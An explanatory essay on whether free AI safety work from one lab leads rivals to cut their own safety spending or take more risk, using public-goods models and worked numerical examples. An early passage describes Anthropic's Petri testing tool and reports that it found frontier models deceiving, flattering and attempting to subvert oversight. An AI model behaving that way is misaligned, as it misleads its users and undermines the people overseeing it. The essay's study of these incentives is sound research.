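# Does one AI lab's free safety work lead its rivals to do less of their own?

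## What free safety work is and how it could backfire

Some frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, give away part of their safety work, and their competitors can use it too. They publish methods for keeping a system under control, release the software they use to test for dangerous behaviour, and sometimes fund outside safety research. *Safety goods* are research, tools, tests, data or funding that reduce the risk from AI systems and that developers other than the paying lab can use. The lab that pays is the *provider*. A *laggard* is a competing developer that spends less on safety than the provider thinks it should, though it may be behind the provider in capability or well ahead of it.

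A lab that shares safety work for free usually hopes to make the laggard's systems safer. But the laggard may respond by spending less on its own safety work, or by taking risks it would otherwise have avoided. Either response reduces the safety benefit, and a strong enough one could cancel it.

### One provider, one laggard, one tool

In October 2025 Anthropic, the US lab behind the Claude models, released Petri, a free program that tests AI models for bad behavior. According to Anthropic, one AI model (the auditor) stages scenarios for the model under test, and another (the judge) scores the transcripts for signs of deception, flattery or willingness to help with harmful requests. The announcement, *Petri* (2025), reports that tests of 14 frontier models, using 111 starting instructions, brought out behaviors including deception and attempts to subvert oversight.

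Suppose a lagging lab has 20 safety engineers and is about to have ten of them spend a year building a testing program when a provider publishes one just as good. The lab no longer needs those ten engineers to build its own. It could move them to product work. It could keep them on safety but treat good test results as a reason to launch something it would have held back. It could cite the results to a journalist or a regulator and do little else. Or it could have the ten engineers work on the faults the program finds, and hire more people if it finds many.

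### Which safety goods are public goods

Economists call something a *public good* if one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by these two properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve has neither property, so it is a private good. A satellite network is a club good, because it can serve one more user at no loss to the rest but its owner can shut people out. In the paper's account, safety knowledge often behaves like a public good, even if patents or secrecy restrict access to it for a time, but computing infrastructure, research funding and specialist talent do not.

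Applied to the things that labs actually give, the two tests come out roughly as follows.

| Safety good | Does one lab's use leave less for another? | Can the provider keep a rival out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published method or open-source tool | No | No, once it is public |
| Incident reports within an industry body | No | Yes, if the rival is not a member |
| Staff time on loan | Yes | Yes |
| Grant of computing power | Yes | Yes |
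| Access to evaluators whom the provider pays | Yes, while evaluators are scarce | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is a real example of the second row. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that its members have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information.

Publishing safety work reaches every laggard at almost no extra cost, but the provider can't choose among them or ask for something in return. A provider that grants computing power can do both, but the chips that run safety tests can also train a stronger model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a mathematical model of competing developers, shows that cheaper inputs can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with added computing power. In the same model, subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more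 careful than its competitors can often do harm.

Anyone can read a published method, but not every lab can use it. Applying it takes expertise, which Blomquist and colleagues point out may be scarce. A lagging lab with no safety staff can download everything and gain very little.

### Why a lab gives them away

One reason for a lab to give away safety work is that labs share the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that race for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. On that assumption, an accident at the laggard hurts the provider as much as one of its own, so the provider benefits from an inexpensive way to make the laggard's system safer. The assumption also helps explain why there are laggards, since each of three equal labs would consider only about a third of the danger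 that its own haste adds. Gan's model concerns speed and keeps safety effort fixed, so it is an inference, though a short one, that shared danger gives labs a reason to share safety work.

Labs also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects frontier AI to face a similar problem, because a serious accident at one developer could ruin the reputation of all. A lab that helps its rivals avoid accidents is therefore protecting its own market. But a shared reputation is a public good, so a careless firm can benefit from the other firms' caution without being careful itself. The nuclear operators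 responded to this problem with inspections, report cards and peer pressure, which require much more of a careless firm than free safety work does.

The third motive is influence over standards. When Petri came out, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic hoped the release would make this kind of alignment research, which aims at systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, standard for all developers. A lab whose test becomes the usual one has a large say in what counts as a safe model. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, so that people across the industry will see Petri's results as neutral. Anthropic gave up some control in order to gain the credibility that a standard needs.

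These motives don't all require the same thing of the laggard. A provider that wants its test to become the standard has succeeded once rivals run it, whatever they then do with their own safety staff. If the provider fears a shared catastrophe, it needs the laggard's systems to actually become less dangerous. This second purpose is stricter, and free safety work should be judged by it, which means asking whether the work lowers total risk.

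### Four responses

**The laggard cuts its own safety work.** Economists call it *crowding out* when one party contributes less because another party has contributed. It happens when the gift is a *substitute* for work the laggard would have done. This substitution can look efficient, and Felstead lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of sharing methods between labs. When ten engineers can download a program instead of rebuilding it, the laggard's own safety work falls if they move to the product team, but not if they take up another safety problem.

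Blomquist and colleagues warn that potential providers of free safety research may also invest less in it if everyone expects them to share the results and pay for it alone.

**The laggard keeps its safety work but builds or releases something riskier.** This is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a given action has become safer. It stems from the *safety-performance tradeoff*, the choice between making a system safer and making it more capable or releasing it sooner. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* draws this tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a developer that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But a developer under pressure from competitors may use the improvement to raise performance instead, and end up about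 as risky as before. Seat belts and bicycle helmets seem to lose only part of their benefit in this way, but competition makes the loss larger.

Free safety work also doesn't change labs' reasons for racing. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe when each devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. Raising that share to 25 percent at every lab lowers the probability to 53.6 percent, whereas a shared rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures rest on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts, but the gap between them suggests that safety work may have a limited effect while the race continues.

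*Crowding out* and *risk compensation* are easy to confuse because both make free safety work less valuable than it seems. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes them with a hypothetical lab that does no safety work. This lab has no safety work to crowd out, but it can still compensate for outside safety research by pushing its capabilities further. Proof that a lagging lab kept its safety budget steady therefore doesn't rule out risk compensation.

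**The laggard relies on others for rescue or credit.** *Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear part of any resulting loss. The classic example is a driver who is less careful because he is insured. Trout uses a separate term, *charity hazard*, for firms that count on a government bailout. A laggard might similarly count on the provider to publish a fix for the next problem. That expectation is enough to make the laggard take less care, so this response can begin before the provider releases any particular piece of free safety work and continue after it stops releasing such work.

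*Reputational cover* is credit for safety, or relief from criticism and regulation, that a laggard gets from work it did not do. Suppose the hypothetical laggard publishes a good score from the provider's well-regarded program, and a regulator who was about to ask it awkward questions moves on to another company. The laggard has not reassigned any engineers or changed any products, but the pressure that might have led it to do more safety work next year is gone. This loss will not appear in its accounts.

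**The laggard does more safety work.** *Crowding in* happens when one party's contribution leads another to contribute more. It is most likely when the free work is a *complement*, something that makes the laggard's own work more worthwhile or requires more of it. Petri is partly a complement. It flags worrying transcripts for people to review, as SiliconANGLE noted, and a lab that receives several hundred of them must either find someone to read them or ignore them. The same tool can also be a substitute, because it removes the work of building a test even as it adds the work of fixing what the test finds.

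### When a gift defeats its purpose

The *displacement rate* measures crowding out as the amount by which a rival cuts its own safety work for each unit of safety work it receives. A negative rate means crowding in. The invented laggard did 20 engineer-years of safety work a year and received a program worth ten. If it moves four engineers to product work, the rate is 4/10, or 0.4, and its systems get 16 + 10 = 26 engineer-years of safety work, six more than before. If it moves ten, the rate is 1, the total is back at 20, and the provider has in effect paid for ten of the laggard's product engineers.

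Partial displacement thus leaves a gain, and full displacement leaves none at this laggard, though the provider and every other user still have the program. The laggard probably won't deliberately cut further, because if it was content with 20, it has no reason to settle for less when ten of them come free. It might overrate the program and cut too far, in which case the harm comes from running a more dangerous system than it believes it is.

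Added risk can leave everyone less safe than if the provider had shared nothing. Suppose that the laggard releases one system a year, that each release carries a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, and that the program halves that chance. If the laggard still makes one release a year, the yearly risk falls to 1 percent. Two releases bring it back to about 2 percent, and four bring it to nearly 4 percent, about twice the risk without the program. The two kinds of loss can also add to each other, because the ten engineers who left safety may make the extra releases possible.

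Modeling Cooperation treat a net increase in risk as an edge case that rests on restrictive assumptions, although they think competition can cancel the whole benefit. *Notes on risk compensation* takes net harm more seriously, especially where safety fears are holding a developer far below what it could otherwise build, but still expects the offset to be partial in most cases. The sensible starting guess is that free safety work helps, but less than it first appears to. Anyone who claims that a particular piece of free safety work does net harm should be able to name the extra risk that the laggard would take.

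A person judging a gift can work through these questions in order, beginning with the laggard's own budget, where the possible loss has a ceiling:

1. What safety work of this kind would the laggard do without the gift, and how much of it would it drop?
2. Would the laggard build or release something riskier because the gift made that safer, or because the gift itself improved its product?
3. Might it follow the provider's example instead, and do more?
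4. Which customers, critics, insurers or regulators would press the laggard less hard once it had the gift?
5. What has anyone measured on these points, and did they measure it at AI developers or in some other field?
6. Could the provider give something else, or give it on other terms, so that more of the help turns into added safety?

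## Estimating how much of its own safety work a rival would drop

The standard economic model of voluntary contributions to a public good gives a first estimate of how much a laggard would cut its own safety work after receiving help. The model's best-known result is that, under certain conditions, outside support adds nothing to the total. A gift from one lab to another usually doesn't meet those conditions, and anyone judging the gift needs to find out how the laggard's situation differs from them.

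### The neutrality theorem

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, considers a group of people who each divide an income between private goods and contributions to a single public good. Each person cares about the total amount of the public good, not who pays for it, and chooses the split they like best, taking the others' contributions as given. The group is at a *Nash equilibrium* when nobody would gain by changing their own contribution alone. The total is then too low by the group's own standards, because each person pays the full cost of their contribution and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

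Now move some income from one contributor to another. One might expect the total to rise if the money goes to the person who is keener on the public good, but Warr proved that it stays the same. With one private good, and a price of 1 for each unit of either good, the proof goes like this:

1. Person i has income yᵢ, keeps cᵢ for private use and contributes gᵢ, so yᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ. The total, G, is the sum of all contributions.
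2. At person i's best choice, one more unit of G is worth exactly as much to them as the unit of private spending it costs. That condition involves only cᵢ and G, so for any given G it determines private spending: cᵢ = fᵢ(G). The person's income does not appear in it.
3. Adding up everyone's budgets gives Y = f₁(G) + … + fₙ(G) + G, where Y is the group's total income. Individual incomes have dropped out, so G depends only on Y.

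Since G stays the same, each person's private spending does too. Anyone who gains or loses money must therefore raise or lower their contribution by exactly that amount. This holds however much the contributors' tastes differ.

Suppose Warr's contributors are two labs, A and B, with 90 each to spend. Each lab adds the other's safety contribution to its own budget and wants total safety spending to be a fifth of that sum. Each then contributes 10, so the total is 20, a fifth of 90 + 10. If 5 moves from A to B, A has 85 and contributes 5, while B has 95 and contributes 15. The total is still 20, and each lab still keeps 80 for everything else.

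Under the neutrality theorem, redistributing wealth among existing contributors leaves the total amount of the public good unchanged, provided that nobody loses more than they were contributing. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved this in a more general model and worked out what happens when transfers exceed that limit. A large enough transfer changes who contributes, and that changes the total. If lab B gets 30 of lab A's money, lab A has 60 left and contributes nothing, while lab B has 120 and contributes 24, so the total rises from 20 to 24.

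Reversing the same example shows that a gift of money can reduce total safety spending. *Guest editor's introduction* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprising results of the 1986 paper that making incomes more equal may reduce the amount of a public good. Suppose the rich lab, which has 120, gives the poor one 30 in cash with no conditions. Both now have 90, and total safety spending falls from 24 to 20, because the money has moved from the only lab that was paying for safety to one that would spend most of it on its product.

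Laboratory subjects behave roughly as Warr's theorem predicts, although in one test, reported in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, they adjusted by less than predicted. The theorem's conditions matter more than its accuracy in the laboratory, because a gift of safety work doesn't redistribute anything among contributors in the way the theorem assumes.

### Why a gift from the provider's own budget is different

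A closely related theorem concerns governments. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods*, explain that a small tax on contributors has no effect when the government spends the money on the public good they already support, because each contributor gives less by the amount of the tax. If a government takes 5 from each of the two labs with 90 and spends the 10 on safety, each lab cuts its own contribution from 10 to 5 and the total remains 20. The offset stops working once a contributor's tax exceeds what they were giving voluntarily, since nobody can cut a contribution below zero.

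This is where the idea that public support crowds out private support dollar for dollar comes from. It depends on the contributors paying for the support themselves. After the tax, lab A has 5 less of its own money, but others give 5 more in total, because the government gives 10 and lab B gives 5 less. Lab A's own money plus what others give is still 100, so it still wants a total of 20.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, write the amount of public good that a contributor wants as a function of the sum of its own wealth and everyone else's contributions. A tax-funded program leaves that sum unchanged, but a gift of safety work from a provider's own budget raises it, because the provider doesn't tax the laggard. Suppose that one of the two labs becomes a provider and raises its contribution from 10 to 20. The laggard's sum rises from 100 to 110, so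 it now wants a total of 22 and cuts its own contribution from 10 to 2. The provider's extra 10 units therefore add only 2 units of safety to the total.

In this model, the displacement rate is 1 minus the share of an extra unit of resources that the laggard would put into safety. A laggard that would spend 20 cents of an extra dollar on safety has a rate of 0.8. The gift adds nothing to safety only if the laggard would spend none of the extra dollar on it.

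The calculation assumes that the provider funds the free safety work by spending less on something other than safety. If it moves staff from its own safety teams instead, the loss of their work there offsets part of the laggard's gain and needs to be subtracted before considering displacement.

### A laggard with 100 to spend

Many safety goods are used to make the laggard's own systems safer, and these can be analyzed by looking at the laggard alone. Suppose it has 100 to spend and wants a fifth of its resources, including the gift, to go to safety. Its own safety spending is then 0.2 × (100 + gift) − gift, or 20 − 0.8 × gift, and can't go below zero.

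| Gift | Laggard's own safety spending | Total safety | Laggard's spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 88 |
| 20 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Up to a gift of 25, each unit of free safety work adds 0.2 units to the laggard's total safety work and frees 0.8 units for its product. Beyond 25, the laggard would still like to shift more of its budget to the product, but it has no safety spending left to cut, so each further unit adds to safety in full. At a gift of 40, the laggard has dropped 20 units of its own safety work, an average displacement rate of 0.5.

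The figure of one fifth is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Here is how a gift of 10 affects laggards that each have a budget of 100 but want to spend different shares of their resources on safety.

| Share the laggard wants for safety | Own spending before the gift | Own spending after | Total after | Gain from a gift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 9% | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
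| 20% | 20 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 55 | 5 |

The least careful laggard gains as much as the most careful one. It would like to cut its own safety work by 95 percent of the amount it receives, but it has only 5 units to cut. The gift helps least when the laggard was already doing about as much safety work as the gift contains. For a provider choosing what to build, the amount of safety work the laggard already does therefore matters at least as much as its attitude to safety.

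The displacement rate depends on the share of *additional* resources the laggard would spend on safety, which can differ a good deal from its average share. An outsider may be able to estimate this from a funding round. Suppose a lab's budget doubles from 100 to 200 and its safety spending rises from 20 to 25. It now spends 12.5 percent of its budget on safety, but it spent only 5 percent of the new money that way, which implies a displacement rate of 0.95.

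Some labs don't decide by shares. A lab that aims for a fixed standard, such as whatever a large customer requires, will drop one unit of its own work for each unit it receives, because it wants only enough to meet the standard. A lab whose board sets the safety budget once a year will drop nothing until the board meets again. Its rate can therefore be zero in the months after a gift and high a year later, when the board reconsiders how many people the safety team needs.

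A laggard can also cut its own safety work before any gift arrives. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, study contributors who don't know one another's budgets. In the cases they solve, each contributor needs only a forecast of the others' average contribution to choose its own. A laggard with 100 to spend that expects an even chance of a gift of 10 will plan for 5 and cut its own work from 20 to 16. It ends up with 26 of safety work in total if the gift comes and 16 if it doesn't. Barbieri and Malueg also find that crowding out can exceed one for one, but their example relies on a proportional income tax that makes contributors' incomes less variable, and a gift between labs has no such effect.

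The example also assumes constant prices, but safety researchers are scarce. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the neutrality theorem depends on contributors ignoring how their contributions change the relative prices of private goods. That result is about private goods, but prices matter in a simpler way when labs hire from the same small group of people. If the provider recruits heavily to produce its gift and pay rises by 10 percent, the 12 units that the laggard still spends will buy only 10.9 units of work. The gift of 10 then raises the total from 20 to 20.9 instead of 22. A gift that reuses work the provider had already done for itself does not raise pay in this way.

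Finally, a laggard may fund several kinds of safety work from the same budget, such as testing its models, filtering their output and guarding them against theft. Faias and colleagues describe how, when money moves between two people who support different public goods, someone who contributes to both can shift money from one to the other and restore the original totals. A laggard could do something similar internally by moving testers to security after receiving free testing software. But a gift can also displace a different kind of safety work, since a manager who thinks of safety as a single budget may respond to free tests by postponing a hire in security.

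### A laggard that does no safety work

A laggard with no safety spending has none to cut, so it is the safest recipient of free safety work as far as displacement is concerned. The neutrality theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to existing contributors, and the formula above gives a displacement rate of zero.

But a lab can contribute nothing either because it doesn't value safety enough to pay for any, or because it values safety and is satisfied with what others supply. *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes on voluntary provision, shows that when two people have unequal wealth, the poorer one may contribute nothing while the richer one pays for everything. A lab with a preferred share of one fifth contributes only if its budget is more than four times what others already provide, so the laggard with 100 to spend stops contributing once others provide 25.

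The difference matters when somebody judges a whole program of gifts rather than the next one. Suppose this laggard has received 30 units a year for some time and spends nothing of its own, but would spend 20 without the gifts. Another 10 units would raise the total by 10, even though the program has displaced 20 units a year. The laggard's current budget doesn't show that displacement, so an observer would have to look at its spending before the gifts began, or at similar labs that can't use them.

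Displacement returns as the laggard grows. Suppose its budget doubles to 200 while the gift stays at 30. It now wants a fifth of the combined 230, which is 46, to go to safety, so it spends 16 of its own. Without the gift it would have spent 40. Even if a small lab has no safety team to cut, the gift displaces safety staff it would have hired as it grew.

### When the laggard can use only part of the gift

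A provider builds safety goods for its own systems first. A test may assume access to parts of a model that the laggard's software doesn't expose, and a method that works on one model may need months of adjustment on another. Suppose the laggard can use only half of a gift of 10. If it knows this, it treats the gift as 5, and its own spending falls from 20 to 16 instead of 12. The displacement rate per unit given is 0.4, half the earlier figure. The benefit also halves, because the total rises from 20 to only 16 + 5 = 21 instead of 22. A low displacement rate can therefore mean that the gift is nearly useless to the laggard, so it isn't good news without evidence that the laggard uses what it received.

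The result is worse if the laggard believes the whole gift works. It cuts its own spending to 12, expecting 10 working units, but gets only 5. Its total is then 17, less than the 20 it had before the gift. In general, a laggard that would drop 0.8 units for each unit it believes it has received ends up less safe whenever less than 80 percent of the gift works as advertised. The less a lab would cut in response to a gift, the more room there is for error. At a displacement rate of 0.4, only 40 percent of the gift has to work for the laggard to be as safe as before. The provider can reduce this danger with little effort by stating what its work doesn't cover.

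A lab's ability to use outside work, and to tell how much of it works, depends on the people it already has. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who study how firms innovate, called this ability *absorptive capacity*. They argued that a firm acquires it largely by doing its own research, so in-house research is useful beyond the discoveries it produces. Suppose the laggard needs to do 5 units of its own safety work to make use of any outside work. After a gift of 30 units, the simple formula predicts that it will do none of its own. But with nobody to install or interpret the gift, it would have no safety at all and would need to do 20 units of its own work to get back to where it was. Keeping 5 units gives it 35 in total, so it keeps them.

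Absorptive capacity thus means that a laggard that wants the gift must spend some minimum on its own safety work. A lab that spends nothing on safety may even hire its first safety staff, because 5 units of its own now bring 30 more. But a lab that cares very little about safety won't hire them, and the gift will go unused.

### Work a lab would keep doing anyway

In Warr's model, a contributor is just as happy when somebody else pays. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, regards the predictions that follow from this as extreme and implausible. He proposes that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he calls a *warm glow*, so someone else's gift can't fully replace their own. If the government taxes such a donor a dollar for the same cause, she will cut her own gift by less than a dollar.

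A company can have reasons to want safety work of its own, even though it doesn't feel a warm glow. For example, some researchers will only join a lab where they can do and publish such work. Suppose the laggard with 100 units to spend would spend at least 6 on safety for this reason, whatever anyone else did. After a gift of 20, it would spend 6 instead of 4, for a total of 26. After a gift of 40, it would still spend 6, for a total of 46.

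In this example the laggard's response weakens as the gift grows, because the work it has left is work it doesn't want to give up. Ottoni-Wilhelm and Vesterlund derive a similar pattern from Andreoni's model, and in their experiment crowding out fell as others gave more. But their subjects felt only a weak warm glow and gave mostly out of concern for the cause. Kotchen and Wagner's *Crowding In with Impure Altruism* shows that people who enjoy giving may cut back either less or more than people who care only about the total, though economists had generally assumed they would cut back less. So a lab that takes pride in its safety team won't necessarily cut back less than one that doesn't.

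Commercial value is probably the stronger protection, because much safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do something dangerous and is also easier to sell. The lecture notes treat such work as an *impure public good*, where contributors get more from their own contributions than from other people's. Suppose 12 of the laggard's 20 units pay for themselves in this way, and the gift can't replace their commercial value. The laggard will keep those 12, so a gift of 20 displaces only 8, and total safety is 32 instead of the 24 in the first table.

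A rival may drop even profitable safety work if free work meets the same commercial need. For example, a lab that builds a filter to keep its chatbot from embarrassing a corporate customer has no reason to keep building one if a free filter satisfies that customer. The estimate therefore depends on whether the rival's own safety work would still make money once the free work is available.

### How the labs' contributions combine

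So far every unit of safety work has counted the same, whoever did it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of the contributions to it. For goods he called *best-shot*, only the largest single contribution counts, and for those he called *weakest-link*, only the smallest does.

Software reliability has examples of all three. Several people looking for faults in the same program find more together than any one of them would alone, so their efforts add up. The quality of the overall design may depend on the best designer. A single careless programmer can leave a hole that lets an attacker in, no matter how careful the others were.

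Suppose the provider puts in 30 units and the laggard 20, and then the laggard cuts its own effort to 10.

| How efforts combine | Total before the cut | Total after the cut | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 40 | Hours spent finding faults in a shared testing tool |
| Best single effort | 30 | 30 | Discovering a training method that every lab can use |
| Weakest link | 20 | 10 | Keeping a dangerous capability out of criminals' hands when several labs' models have it |

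If only the best effort counts, the laggard can drop its own research and lose nothing, because everybody would have used the provider's result anyway. Displacement is then high but mostly harmless, unless the second team might have found a different method or caught a mistake in the provider's. If the weakest effort determines the overall result, any cut by the laggard lowers that result, and the laggard suffers too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* accordingly predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and its experiments support this prediction.

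Gifts can displace a laggard's own safety work even in a weakest-link problem. The strength of the provider's own link gives the laggard little reason to cut back. But when the provider strengthens the laggard's link, say by giving it security software, the software adds to the laggard's own security work and can replace some of it. A laggard that was content with 20 units of security can take 10 from the provider and drop up to 10 of its own. The first table in this section applies to this case too.

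Real problems usually lie between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) extends the theory to "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the smallest or largest contribution counts most but the others count too. Preventing a shared AI disaster is a weaker-link good, because the most careless lab adds most to the risk but a careful lab can also have an accident.

### Each lab's care depends on the others'

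Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied risks of this sort under the name *interdependent security*. Their best-known example is an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but also accepts bags transferred from airlines that don't. A bomb can still arrive in a transferred bag, so the airline gets less protection for the same cost. Each airline therefore has more reason to pay for screening when the others screen too.

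*Safety and performance with competing managers* describes a model of AI developers with the same structure. Each lab has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster at any lab hurts all of them. If a lab's safety level is s, its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s). The chance that no lab causes a disaster is the product of the labs' individual chances of avoiding one.

A provider that makes its own systems safer can give the laggard more reason to pay for safety work. Suppose the laggard expects to earn 100 units if neither lab has a disaster and nothing otherwise. For 7 units, paid in advance, it can raise its own chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 90 percent. If the provider's chance is only 50 percent, the purchase raises the chance that both labs avoid a disaster from 40 to 45 percent. That is worth 5 units, so the laggard doesn't buy. If the provider's chance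 is 90 percent, the joint chance rises from 72 to 81 percent, which is worth 9 units, so the laggard buys.

Giving free safety work to the laggard can have the opposite effect. Suppose it raises the laggard's own chance from 80 to 90 percent, and the next improvement would raise it from 90 to 95 percent for the same 7 units. Even with a careful provider, that improvement is worth only 4.5 units, so the laggard doesn't make it. The same work may have both effects if the provider also uses it, and the net effect depends on how much it improves each lab's systems.

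The encouraging half of this result depends on safety costing money up front. It weakens if safety instead costs the laggard sales that a disaster would have wiped out anyway. The same model includes a two-lab example in which a risky action triples a lab's payoff but brings a one-in-two chance that both labs get nothing. If both labs act safely, each gets 1. A lab that takes the risk alone can expect 1.5 and leaves its rival with an expected 0.5. If both take the risk, each can expect 0.75. Each lab does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, but when both take it, they end up worse off than if both had acted safely. The provider's caution doesn't change the laggard's choice, because it doubles the laggard's expected payoff from either action, from 0.5 to 1 for staying safe and from 0.75 to 1.5 for taking the risk.

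### Which safety goods replace a laggard's own work

Whether a safety good is a substitute for the laggard's own safety work or a complement to it depends mainly on what the laggard still has to do after receiving it. A ready-made classifier, which is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content, needs few people to keep it running. An incident report, which describes something that went wrong at another lab, is useful only once someone at the laggard checks whether the same thing could happen there.

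The classification below is a judgment based on the reasoning in this section, and it assumes a laggard that has a small safety team and builds its own models. A lab with no safety team would benefit less from every item except the classifier. A matching gift, where the provider gives only as much as the laggard spends, could turn some of the substitutes into complements.

| Safety good | Mostly a substitute or a complement? | Reason |
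|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods (published ways to train a model to pursue its makers' goals) | Substitute for research, complement to applying it | The laggard no longer has to discover the method, and under the best-effort rule little is lost if it stops trying. It still needs staff to adapt the method to its own model and to check that it worked. |
| Test suites | Substitute for building tests, complement to repairing faults | The laggard can drop its own test-building. Each fault that the tests find creates work, but only if the laggard chooses to act on it. |
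| Ready-made classifiers | Substitute | The classifier does the job of the laggard's own filter and may satisfy the same customers, so even commercially useful work is exposed. |
| Incident reports | Complement | The laggard could not have produced a report of another lab's accident, so there is little to drop. Using the report means inspecting its own systems. |
| Staff training | Complement | Training makes each safety employee more productive and has no value without employees to train. The laggard might save the cost of its own courses, which is small next to salaries. |

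## Checking whether a rival turns extra safety into extra risk

A rival that keeps all its safety engineers can still cancel the benefit of another lab's free safety work by building something more dangerous. Anything that makes a powerful system safer also makes it more attractive to build and sell. Staff training and incident reports can therefore lead to more dangerous systems as easily as a ready-made classifier can, even though they hardly displace the rival's own safety work. How much extra risk the rival takes depends mostly on how much it was holding back for fear of an accident.

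### A single lab that does no safety work

The economist Philip Trammell builds *Notes on risk compensation* around the hypothetical lab that does no safety work of its own. Outsiders do some safety work, and the lab then decides how capable a system to deploy. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, which Trammell calls survival. The model has three quantities:

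- S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done.
- C is how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. Trammell measures it by its value to the lab, so one more unit of C makes a safe outcome worth one more unit.
- k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. A catastrophe counts as 0, so survival is worth C + k to the lab.

Trammell sets the probability of survival at exp(−C/S), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −C/S. It equals 1 if the lab deploys nothing, falls as C rises, and rises with S. The lab's best choice follows from these definitions:

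1. The lab's expected payoff is exp(−C/S) × (C + k).
2. A small increase in C raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit, and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion of 1/S.
3. The lab raises C until the two proportions are equal, which happens when C + k = S, or C = S − k. If S is no larger than k, even a little capability costs more in danger than it is worth, and the lab deploys nothing.
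4. Putting C = S − k back into the formula gives a survival probability of exp(k/S − 1). If k is positive, this falls as S rises.

When k = 1 and there are 2 units of safety work, the lab chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If outsiders double their safety work to 4 units and the lab changes nothing, survival rises to 78 percent. But the lab now prefers C = 3 because that raises its expected payoff from 1.56 to 1.89, even though it lowers the probability of survival to exp(−0.75), or about 47 percent.

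Survival falls because the lab more than doubles its capability when safety work doubles. Each step up in capability is now half as dangerous, so the lab keeps adding capability until C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3.

If k is 0, meaning the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, C exactly doubles and survival stays at 37 percent whatever outsiders do. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, so in this model safety work usually lowers that chance.

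The result doesn't depend entirely on the exponential formula. A commenter objected that some uses of AI carry no existential risk, so the risk should not begin with the first unit of capability. Trammell replied with a formula for the probability of survival, 1 − C²/S, in which the risk begins very gradually. With k = 0, the lab chooses C so that this probability is two thirds at every level of S, so it again fully offsets any increase in S.

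### A cap on capability

So far, the model has put no limit on how much the lab can gain by raising C. In practice, costs, available chips or the law limit what a lab can gain at any given time. Trammell therefore adds a cap, the highest C the lab could choose even if safety were no concern. With k = 1 and a cap of 1, the same increase in safety work has the opposite effect.

| Safety work (S) | Capability without a cap | Survival without a cap | Capability with a cap of 1 | Survival with a cap of 1 |
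|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 0.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

At S = 2 the lab is already at the cap, so it can't respond to more safety work by raising C, and survival rises from about 61 to 78 percent. Below that point, safety work makes things worse even with the cap, because it leads a lab that was deploying nothing to start deploying. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had very little to gain from flying recklessly.

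The sudden change at the cap results from the simple mathematics. Trammell expects that, in practice, compensation would weaken gradually as a lab approaches its limit and never quite disappear.

Governments could also impose a cap. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't cap how fast they develop. It may therefore raise S while leaving each lab free to raise C.

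Safety work that protects only the systems a lab was going to deploy anyway has much the same effect as a cap. Suppose the increase from 2 to 4 units works only for systems with C no higher than 1, and more capable systems remain as dangerous as before. The lab gets 1.56 by staying at C = 1 and less than 1.22 by going further, so it stays, and survival rises to 78 percent without a cap. A filter tuned to the laggard's current model is closer to this case than a general method for controlling much stronger models is.

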